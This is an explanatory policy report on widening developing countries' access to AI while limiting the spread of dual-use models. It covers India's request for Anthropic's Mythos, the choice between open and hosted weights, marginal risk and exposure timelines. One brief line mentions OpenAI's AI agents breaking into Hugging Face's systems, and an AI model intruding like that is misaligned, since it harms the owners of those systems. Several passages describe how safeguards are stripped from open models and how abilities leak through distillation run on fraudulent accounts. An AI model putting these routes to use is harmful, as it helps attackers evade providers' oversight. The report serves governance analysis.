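# Sharing AI with developing countries while limiting the spread of dual-use models

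## What is being shared, and why it can be dangerous

AI could help developing countries (those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income) defend their networks, fight disease and run public services. Some of the same models could help an attacker break into those networks, or help someone build a weapon. Governments and AI companies that want to widen access therefore have to decide which abilities to let spread, to whom, and in what form.

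The National Payments Corporation of India runs the Unified Payments Interface, one of the systems that carry India's billions of digital payments a year. According to The Paypers' *India tests banking systems against Mythos AI threat*, the corporation sought access in the spring of 2026 to Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, to look for zero-day flaws, which are weaknesses that a system's makers do not yet know about and so have not repaired. Anthropic had so far given the model to a small group of organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, through a programme called Project Glasswing. A thief with Mythos could run the same search on the same system and exploit the flaws instead of repairing them.

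Refusing such a request also carries risks. In Business Standard's *Nervous Indian fintech firms push Anthropic for early access to Mythos*, Harshil Mathur, who heads the Indian payments firm Razorpay, spoke of a race against time, since attackers might get a comparable tool before his engineers did. The damage would also spread beyond India, because the Indian company Infosys supplies its Finacle banking software to financial firms around the world. Roy, Bhatia and Sen's *Mythos threat* reported that Infosys did not have access to Mythos and was using another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch flaws. Indian officials said in the same article that Anthropic had left the decision on access to the US government. A few unnamed Indian organisations got access that June, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Later in the year,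 the state cybersecurity agency began its own tests on limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

Mythos was a frontier model when India asked for it, meaning it was one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. It was also a dual-use model, because its abilities have civilian uses but could also seriously help with cyberattacks, weapons work or military operations.

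Developers train a model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. A developer can offer hosted access, which means it keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). It can then log, limit or cut off their use. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

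The choice between hosting a model and sharing its weights matters because of safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also filter requests and answers. A user of a hosted model has to get past these safeguards each time, while someone with the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

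NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US government's telecommunications agency, cites a case from OpenAI, which told the agency that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-affiliated hacking groups that were using the hosted models GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, but the reasoning is sound. NTIA also inferred from the episode that attackers may well use hosted models even when open ones are available. Hosting gives a provider the chance to notice misuse and end it, but does not prevent it.

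Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. Publishing a model's weights does not always cause proliferation, because an attacker may already have other tools that are equally effective. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. If a release does add a dangerous capability, the developer cannot undo it.

### Motives, routes and difficulties

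In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, classify the many proposals for sharing AI. They use "benefit sharing" to mean deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. They identify three motives behind the proposals, three ways benefits could be shared, and five difficulties.

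Economic growth is the most familiar motive for sharing AI. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise productivity and improve services where they live, although some economic analyses suggest that rich countries will gain sooner and more. Other advocates care mainly about technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and without undue outside control. The third motive is geopolitical. A leading AI state might offer access to win customers and allies, to persuade other countries to accept safety standards, or to discourage them from racing to build risky systems themselves. It might also share to protect itself. Dennis and colleagues mention defensive cyber tools, which can stop an attack before it crosses borders, and point out that the United States already gives space surveillance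 data to other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. The Indian request fits this protective motive well.

These motives favour different kinds of sharing. Hosted access may be enough for growth, but it does little for self-determination because the provider can withdraw it. A country that wants independence will prefer its own chips and a copy of the weights, which are the hardest things for a supplier to recall after a mistake. This causes much of the conflict between developing countries and the states that worry about proliferation.

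The routes are development resources, access to finished systems, and money. The table follows Dennis and colleagues' account of these routes but separates the kinds of access because their risks differ so much.

| What the recipient gets | Examples | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Computing power, data, technical talent, knowledge of training methods | Real: the recipient may build or adapt a dangerous model. A supplier can reduce or end cloud computing, but cannot easily do so with delivered chips |
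| Open weights of a dual-use model | A download | Highest: no monitoring and no recall |
| Hosted access to a dual-use model | An app or API, perhaps at a subsidised price | Real, but the provider can monitor and stop use |
| Narrow applications | Tools for one task in health care, farming or public services | Low |
| Basic digital infrastructure | Internet cables, cell towers, affordable devices | Low |
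| Money | Cash transfers, a global fund, a share of AI companies' profits | Almost none directly |

The classification lists misuse as a specific drawback of sharing resources and access, but not of sharing money. A recipient could use money to buy computing power or access to a model, but the purchase would still have to pass whatever controls apply to the thing bought. Sharing money has other problems. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to donate part of their profits above some very high threshold, but shareholders would have an obvious reason to resist when the payment is due.

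The first of the five difficulties is that benefit sharing may be redundant, because markets already spread AI widely. By January 2025 people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and prices were falling quickly, though they were still high for poor users. A month of moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its API (a million tokens, or word fragments, in and a million out) cost about $18 in early 2025, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. A ChatGPT Plus subscription took at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Falling prices may solve much of this problem, but they don't help an organisation that wants a model the developer has decided not to sell. The redundancy objection is therefore weak in the very cases where proliferation is a worry.

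Sharing may also be intractable, because companies and governments would have to bear costs to benefit foreigners. The record on foreign aid is discouraging, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Resources also depend on one another. A country gains little from donated chips, for example, if it has no engineers to use them.

The third difficulty is that sharing may increase risk, and Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. More people could misuse capable systems, for instance for surveillance or biological weapons. More developers at the frontier could also mean stronger pressure to skip safety tests in order to release a product first. Dennis and colleagues allow that the harm could outweigh the benefits, and they note that developing countries might suffer most because they have fewer means to respond.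 These countries therefore have their own reason to care about proliferation, whatever they think of American or Chinese interests.

The last two difficulties concern power. Leading states may hold back technology they regard as strategic, as their export controls on chips show, and they are likely to hold back most when the technology matters most. They may also use what they do share to coerce recipients. A government that relies on a foreign model for its public services is vulnerable if the supplier's government threatens to cut it off. Even well-intended safety rules can have a similar effect. Dennis and colleagues compare them to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restrained the spread of weapons but also entrenched an inequality that non-nuclear states increasingly resent. India's experience with Mythos involved something of both difficulties, since Indian officials had to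 ask the US government for a tool to inspect their own systems.

### How large the gap is

Microsoft publishes regular estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. It divides the world into a Global North and a Global South, which only roughly match the World Bank's income groups. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*, a news story on Microsoft's next edition. The last column is calculated by division.

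| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North as a multiple of South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the North-South divide in AI use as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between the two rates has barely changed, and in the latest quarter use grew proportionally slightly faster in the South. The averages also hide much of the variation between countries. Blu Radio reports 20.2% for Brazil and 25.9% for Colombia, which is closer to the northern average than to the southern one.

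The decimals in these estimates are unreliable. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* explains that the estimates rest mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft products, capture Apple devices only in part, and lack consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran. Microsoft adjusts for internet access and for the mix of devices, and this adjustment must greatly affect the estimates for places where most people go online by phone. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* adds that Microsoft does not yet count some newer AI services and expects China's figure to rise once it does. The general pattern has separate support from Stanford University's AI Index 2026, which found a strong correlation between a country's AI use and its GDP per head, according to Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três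 anos* (2026).

Most causes of the gap in everyday AI use have little to do with frontier models. The Straits Times lists poor access to the internet and electricity, a lack of basic digital skills, and the weaker performance of models in languages other than English. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. They also cite a study that found that 47% of the region's urban residents had internet access, compared with 12% of its rural residents. A donor could therefore do a lot to narrow the gap with cables, cheap phones and training, without passing on any dangerous capability.

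The concentration of computing power and investment determines who can build frontier models. The United States and China control far more computing power than any other country. Computing for one model, Google's Gemini Ultra, cost an estimated $191 million. Governments have begun to fund public computing for researchers, but mostly in rich places such as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

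Research money is just as lopsided. *An Open Door*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes roughly 40% of corporate research and development spending on AI to 100 firms, most of them American or Chinese. It puts private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion for 2024. Exame reports $581.7 billion of corporate AI investment worldwide in 2025, about 130% more than the year before, counting mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export credit bank authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology, according to a count cited by Dennis and colleagues. Subsidies of that size will not turn many developing countries into frontier developers, so for the most capable systems they will depend on what others choose to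 release or host.

### Why general-purpose models make it harder

Rich countries have shared technology with poor ones before, often without much worry about misuse. Donors subsidise vaccines for lower-income countries, and a dose of measles vaccine is of little use to anyone who wants to do harm. Some AI tools are similarly hard to misuse. CSIS describes vision models that learn to predict crop failure or recognise storm damage from images. A donor can consider how someone might abuse such a tool and will probably find few ways that matter.

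Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, because users choose the purpose with each request. The same model that drafts lesson plans can write attack code if its safeguards fail. If the model's weights are open, the recipient can also train it further for purposes its developer never considered. CSIS gives the example of Chinese developers who used Meta's open model Llama as the basis for a potential military tool.

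One option is to share the model without its dangerous capabilities. Dennis and colleagues consider this possible but hard to do in practice, and they warn that the benefits of what remains could be limited. How limited depends on how much the capabilities the recipient wants overlap with the dangerous ones. A health ministry that wants a multilingual assistant for its nurses loses nothing if the model refuses to discuss break-ins. But the Indian payments operator asked for a model that can find software flaws, so removing that ability would defeat the purpose. A narrower model would not help the operator either, because a system that only found software flaws would still be dangerous.

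For general-purpose systems, Dennis and colleagues point instead to structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights, restricts how much users can modify the model's behaviour, and applies stricter safeguards where the risk is greater. They recommend that donors meanwhile go ahead with digital infrastructure and narrow applications, which need no such controls. That advice suits clinics and farms, but a payments operator or a national cybersecurity agency needs the dual-use ability itself, so its supplier has to judge the user and the conditions of use as well as the model.

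## Open-weight models in developing countries

Open release gives developing countries more control over AI than any other way of sharing it, but it leaves the developer with no say over who else uses the model. A payments operator, for example, can download an open-weight model and search its own systems for flaws without anyone's permission, but a thief can download and use the same model just as freely.

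### What a downloaded model offers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for risk, describes several practical benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A ministry can run the model on its own machines, so no citizen's data goes back to the developer. It can adapt the model to a particular task, and it pays only for computing. The developer cannot later change or retire the ministry's copy, and no foreign state can switch it off, which matters to a government that fears a quarrel with Washington or Beijing. Access to new versions is less secure, because a developer can stop publishing them and China, whose firms make the leading open models, has drafted limits on exporting weights.

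Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and this costs far less than training one from nothing. UlizaLlama, a Swahili model built on Meta's Llama, provides health services to expectant mothers in Kenya, according to SpaceDaily. In the Dominican Republic, developers used open-source tools and local data to build Taina, an assistant meant to reflect the country's language and culture. Melissa Muñoz Suro described the project at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #208 Democratising Access to AI with Open Source LLMs*.

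Latam-GPT, led by the Chilean AI centre CENIA, is intended to serve a whole region. SpaceDaily reports that it cost $550,000, funded mostly by the Development Bank of Latin America and CENIA, and was trained on more than eight terabytes of data, mainly in Spanish and Portuguese. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* describes it as a shared base that each country can fine-tune, for instance on Argentine legal documents or Colombian health records. According to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, one early commercial user, the Chilean firm Digevo, is building customer-service tools for airlines and retailers. Use of the model in hospitals was hoped for but had not yet begun.

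These projects show that a modest budget can produce a working local model, but testing whether the tool made Kenyan mothers healthier would require a comparison with similar mothers who did not use it. The Linux Foundation's *Economic and Workforce Impacts of AI in Latin America* (2025), a commissioned report, found that 38% of Latin American organisations were using open-source AI, with Mexico at 65% and Brazil at 46%. Those figures measure adoption, and a firm may adopt a tool without gaining much from it.

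Alejandro Barros of the University of Chile told IntelliNews that Latam-GPT cannot realistically compete with the large global models because it has fewer resources. Tech Policy Press' *What does AI sovereignty mean for Latin America* adds that people will probably choose the dominant models, so the region would remain a consumer of other countries' AI even if it had its own model. This is a serious objection to Latam-GPT as a general assistant, but it matters less for a clinic that needs a model to do one task well in Swahili.

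### What it takes to run one

The weights cost nothing to download, but running them takes chips, power and people. An essay on Africa from the US think tank Brookings cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, which found that only 1% had a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, on their premises. Another 4% paid for GPUs in the cloud, and the remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. In 2022 just over half the people of sub-Saharan Africa had electricity, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year. These figures are a few years old and reflect the situation of individuals more than that of ministries, which can buy a server and a generator. They suggest that a well-funded agency in the capital will be able to run an open model long before a provincial university can.

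Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on consumer GPUs match frontier performance within a year or less. The finding appears in its list *Open-weight models*. A university in a developing country with one good graphics card may therefore be no more than a year behind the frontier.

Another solution is to rent computing power. AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both Chinese models, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI took these prices from the developers' own hosted services, but a ministry that uses those services gives up the privacy and independence that made open weights attractive. Renting from a neutral cloud company is a compromise. CENIA did this for Latam-GPT, building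 the first version on Amazon's cloud while planning to move later versions to a supercomputer in northern Chile.

Skilled staff may be the hardest thing to find. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running the model locally has to handle access controls, logging, monitoring and adversarial testing itself. The provider of a hosted model does much of this work once for all its customers. A ministry with two overstretched engineers may not do it, so its own staff or an intruder could misuse the model without anyone noticing.

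### Why nobody can reverse a release

Anyone who has the weights can copy them, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. If the developer discovers after release that the model gives attackers serious help, it can take down its own copy and publish a warning, but every other copy keeps working. AISI therefore calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model persistent and irreversible.

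Releasing the weights also removes most safeguards. The download doesn't include the provider's filters and monitoring. It does include the model's trained refusals, but further training can reverse them because developers usually add them late in training, on top of knowledge the model already has. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a small team can do this cheaply and that some developers omit safeguards from the start. The French company Mistral released some of its weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation.

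Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that they also altered the model's weights to weaken its refusals, and found that it could still do most of its normal tasks. Fasano and colleagues published this work through Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai and so benefits from the comparison. But AISI, which has no model to sell, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro.

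### Filtering the training data

If users can strip out refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous material. Before training, the developer can remove documents on, say, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Retraining the model to stop refusing would then achieve little, because the model would lack the knowledge. An attacker would have to teach it the subject, which takes data, computing and some expertise.

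In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on biothreat text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

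The method has a serious limit. In the same experiments, the filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if they had a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the general science it had learned. Developers have to filter the data before training, so the method does nothing about models that people have already downloaded.

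Filtering makes a model less useful where the dangerous knowledge overlaps with what users need. Bernardi and colleagues warn that restricting a model's knowledge of virology could hinder students and scientists who fight disease. The overlap is greater in cybersecurity, because much of the skill of finding a flaw comes from understanding code. A developer would struggle to remove that skill without making the model worse at programming. Filtering therefore looks more promising for biology than for cybersecurity.

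### Marginal risk

Stated exactly, the marginal risk of some form of access is a difference between two probabilities:

marginal risk = P(harm with this access) − P(harm with the best alternative already available)

Suppose a criminal gang has a 3% chance of breaking into a certain bank this year with the best tools it can already get, and a 5% chance with a newly released model. The release has a marginal risk of two percentage points. If another company has already published an equally good model, the gang's chance is 5% with or without the new release, and the marginal risk is zero. (The percentages are invented; nobody can estimate them this precisely.)

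The definition needs care because the best alternative differs between attackers. An intelligence service may have tools as good as the new model, while a teenager has none. Small increases also add up, so ten releases that each raise the gang's chance by half a percentage point raise it by five points in total, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

Marginal risk also falls with time. A model that adds a great deal of risk in April may add none by autumn if anyone can then download an equally capable one. How quickly this happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

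### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. AISI measured cyber skills with short tasks that each test a specific skill and with cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack on its own. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer estimate that covers GLM-5.3 and uses a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to cyber tests.

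| Estimate | Open models compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, May 2026 | The best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

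AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its results suggest that open models are catching up in cyber capabilities. Developers of open models can speed this up through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. But the estimates are rough. AISI regards its range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and its ranges lack the active defenders of a well-protected network. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

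*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch AI's general index, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. The post acknowledges that its data are imperfect and that private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions of open models and so make the gap look larger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models, though probably the best open model at its release.

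GLM-5.3 trails closed models by a matter of months, but the estimate depends on the test. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, Kumari reports that it built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, the model that Indian firms had asked for, managed 56. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag on this test was about four months. Barry's index instead puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before Mythos appeared. Perhaps GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos at one kind of attack and is weaker at others.

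### What a five-month head start buys

Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding software flaws, withholds the weights and gives hosted access to selected defenders. Let L be the number of months before attackers can download something comparable. Let D be the number of months a defender waits for access, and R the number it then needs to find its flaws, write patches and install them everywhere. The defender's systems stay open to the new attacks for

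D + R − L months,

or for no time at all if the result is negative. The table takes a lag of five months and works this out for a defender who needs two months for repairs and one who needs nine. If the company publishes the weights at once, D and L are both zero.

| What the company does | Exposure if repairs take 2 months | Exposure if repairs take 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights at once | 2 months | 9 months |
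| Withholds them, and the defender has access from the start | None | 4 months |
| Withholds them, and the defender waits 2 months for access | None | 6 months |
| Withholds them, and the defender gets no access before a comparable open model appears | 2 months | 9 months |

Withholding can shorten a defender's exposure by at most the length of the lag. It removes all exposure for the quick defender with immediate access, with three months to spare, and five of the nine months of exposure for the slow defender.

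The bottom row matters most to developing countries. A defender without early access is exposed for just as long as if the company had published the weights at once, but the exposure starts later. India fared better because a few of its organisations got access to Mythos in June, about two months after its announcement. Many organisations in poorer countries have no such access and depend on repairs made by others. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A bank in Nairobi that uses some of that software benefits from the patches without having access to Mythos, and only needs time to install them. But the Glasswing defenders are unlikely to have repaired a tax system that a ministry commissioned for itself.

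The calculation treats the flaws as a fixed set, though programmers write new ones every day. It also leaves out attackers who steal the closed model or misuse the hosted one, and the danger that attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Epoch AI's list of findings includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 was given fixes to the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An organisation that is slow to install updates may therefore be in more danger after a fix is published than before.

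### The dispute over openness

*Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Access Now, presents openness as a path to long-term independence that can increase people's agency over AI. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, applies a similar argument to national security. If India relies on a closed American model to protect its critical systems, a change in US foreign policy could end that protection. An open model can stay in India, where engineers can modify it and run it continuously at lower cost. The column also claims that open models were already good enough. The security firm Aisle reproduced many of the published Mythos findings with smaller open models, and Hanzhi Liu and colleagues found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome using a group of agents running the open model Kimi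 K2.5.

The Aisle result is weaker evidence than it sounds because a flaw is easier to find again once somebody has announced it. Liu's result is better evidence because those flaws were new. The column compares Anthropic's warnings about Mythos with OpenAI's claim in 2019 that GPT-2, a far weaker model, was too dangerous to release. GLM-5.3 has since supported half of the column's case, because an Indian bank can now download a model that rivals Mythos on at least one demanding test. But it has weakened the other half, because criminals can download the same model, which makes the warnings about Mythos harder to dismiss as hype.

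The Brookings essay on Africa is more doubtful about what openness achieves. It accepts that access to models lets outside researchers examine them and improve their safety. But the company alone decides what to release and to whom, and African researchers remain dependent on that decision and on the company's government. They need computing power as well as models. The essay calls for international commitments to share AI's benefits and suggests that African governments negotiate for access. On this view, relying on an open model is still a form of dependence, because a company chose to publish it and could decline to update it.

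Supporters of withholding weights point out that a developer can publish them later but can never recall them. They also doubt that defenders will make full use of a tool that attackers have too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a disagreement on this point. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about their own examples, since Hugging Face has many skilled AI engineers and most hospitals have none.

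The effect of one company withholding its model's weights also depends on its competitors. If nobody else can build a comparable model for years, withholding the weights protects people during that time but also denies them the benefits of an open model. If a competitor will publish one in five months, withholding the weights affects only what attackers and defenders could do with the model in those five months.

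Bernardi and colleagues start from this second situation and argue that restricting AI becomes less practical as more developers become able to build it. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A government that tried to control every model above a fixed level of ability would end up policing small firms and eventually individuals. They therefore want societies to adapt, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

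Bernardi and colleagues describe three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less worthwhile, for example through agreements to prosecute hackers across borders. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, as when a bank trains its staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Remedy reduces the damage afterwards, through spare systems, quick repair and compensation. They present adaptation as a complement to restriction, but it could also make restriction less necessary, because a society that can withstand attacks made with GLM-5.3 has less reason to fear the open release of the next model like it. AISI similarly treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

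### Where institutions are weak

This third position fits the evidence on the lag better than the hope that dangerous models will stay secret, but it assumes that people will use the time. Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation depends on working institutions and on organisations with the money and technical ability to monitor risks and respond. Avoidance requires police and courts that can pursue a foreign hacker. Defence requires engineers, as does remedy if an attack shuts down an electricity grid. A country with few such police, courts or engineers cannot acquire them in five months.

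Some defences spread easily. A phone that updates its browser automatically protects its owner without help from the state, provided the owner can get online and the maker still supports the phone. A foreign security firm can sell protection to a government that lacks engineers, though the government then depends on another foreign supplier. It is much harder to import an agency that banks trust enough to call within an hour of a break-in.

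Developing countries also differ widely. India has a large software industry and a national cybersecurity agency that can test Mythos for itself. The Democratic Republic of Congo has far fewer specialists, but it also has fewer digital systems to attack. Countries in between may be worst off if people there have moved their money onto phones faster than the state has learned to protect it. Repeated thefts could drive them back to cash and undo years of progress.

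For such countries the repair time may be much longer than any plausible lag, so a developer would be wrong to publish a dangerous model because American or British banks had finished their repairs. But withholding the model does little for these countries unless somebody helps them use the delay. The defender in the table who waits two months for access and needs nine for repairs faces six months of exposure. If the supplier granted access at once and a donor paid for enough engineers to finish the repairs in six months, the exposure would fall to one month. The developer could not achieve this by withholding the weights for longer, because the lag ends when a competitor publishes.

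## How capabilities leak from restricted access

Withholding a model's weights delays the spread of a dangerous ability only as long as the hosted model does not leak. It can leak in five main ways, and what the recipient gets differs greatly from one to the next.

| Path | What the recipient ends up with | Most relevant control |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from hosted answers | A model of their own that imitates the original, usually less capable and without its safeguards | Detecting linked accounts; showing less of the model's reasoning |
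| False identities and stolen credentials | Use of the model until the provider cuts it off, and any answers they saved | Identity checks; filters on requests and answers |
| Access through a contractor or partner | Use of the model, or a copy if the partner holds the weights | Limits on what each partner can reach; logs that someone reads |
| Theft of weights | An exact copy | Physical and computer security |
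| Legitimate users who pass on results | Single outputs, such as an unpatched flaw | Vetting and contracts; filters on answers |

A stolen copy of a model does the most lasting damage, but a single output could be just as serious if it were a working attack on an electricity grid. Most documented leaks combine distillation with false accounts.

### Distillation

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, for legitimate purposes. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes how Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on textbook questions that GPT-3.5 had generated. The Phi models matched or beat models about twice their size on standard tests. A rival can also train on a hosted model's answers without permission.

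In an experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on worked solutions from three commercial models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.4%, so most of the gain came from the worked steps. Worked solutions helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where accuracy reached between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% from questions and answers alone. A frontier developer would start with a far stronger model, so these results are a poor guide to what a large company could gain.

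Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. The later figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Firm | Exchanges counted in February | Exchanges counted in September | Period of the September count |
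|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also named a seventh firm, SenseTime, which had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. In an earlier letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the letter's figures cannot be added to the table's.

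The letter's figures help explain why such campaigns are hard to stop. They work out to about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many honest programmers would exceed, so limiting each account would achieve little. The provider instead has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repetitive requests. It found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

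Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters about the letter either. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said that the American accusations lacked any actual evidence, that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. The last argument is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

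Anthropic competes with these firms and did the counting itself, but others have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee about similar extraction by DeepSeek, and that Google documented attempts against its Gemini models. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the same charge against six firms in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions, or the list may be wrong.

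The evidence that large-scale extraction took place is fairly strong, but it is much less clear how much it contributed to the resulting models, because the number of exchanges does not measure what a model learned from them. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' development strategy, while the Chinese ministry credits years of basic research. A model could have benefited from both.

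Distillation can also spread abilities that the questions did not cover. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. The distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so if the accusations are right, both ministries and attackers can download models with abilities that partly leaked from American ones.

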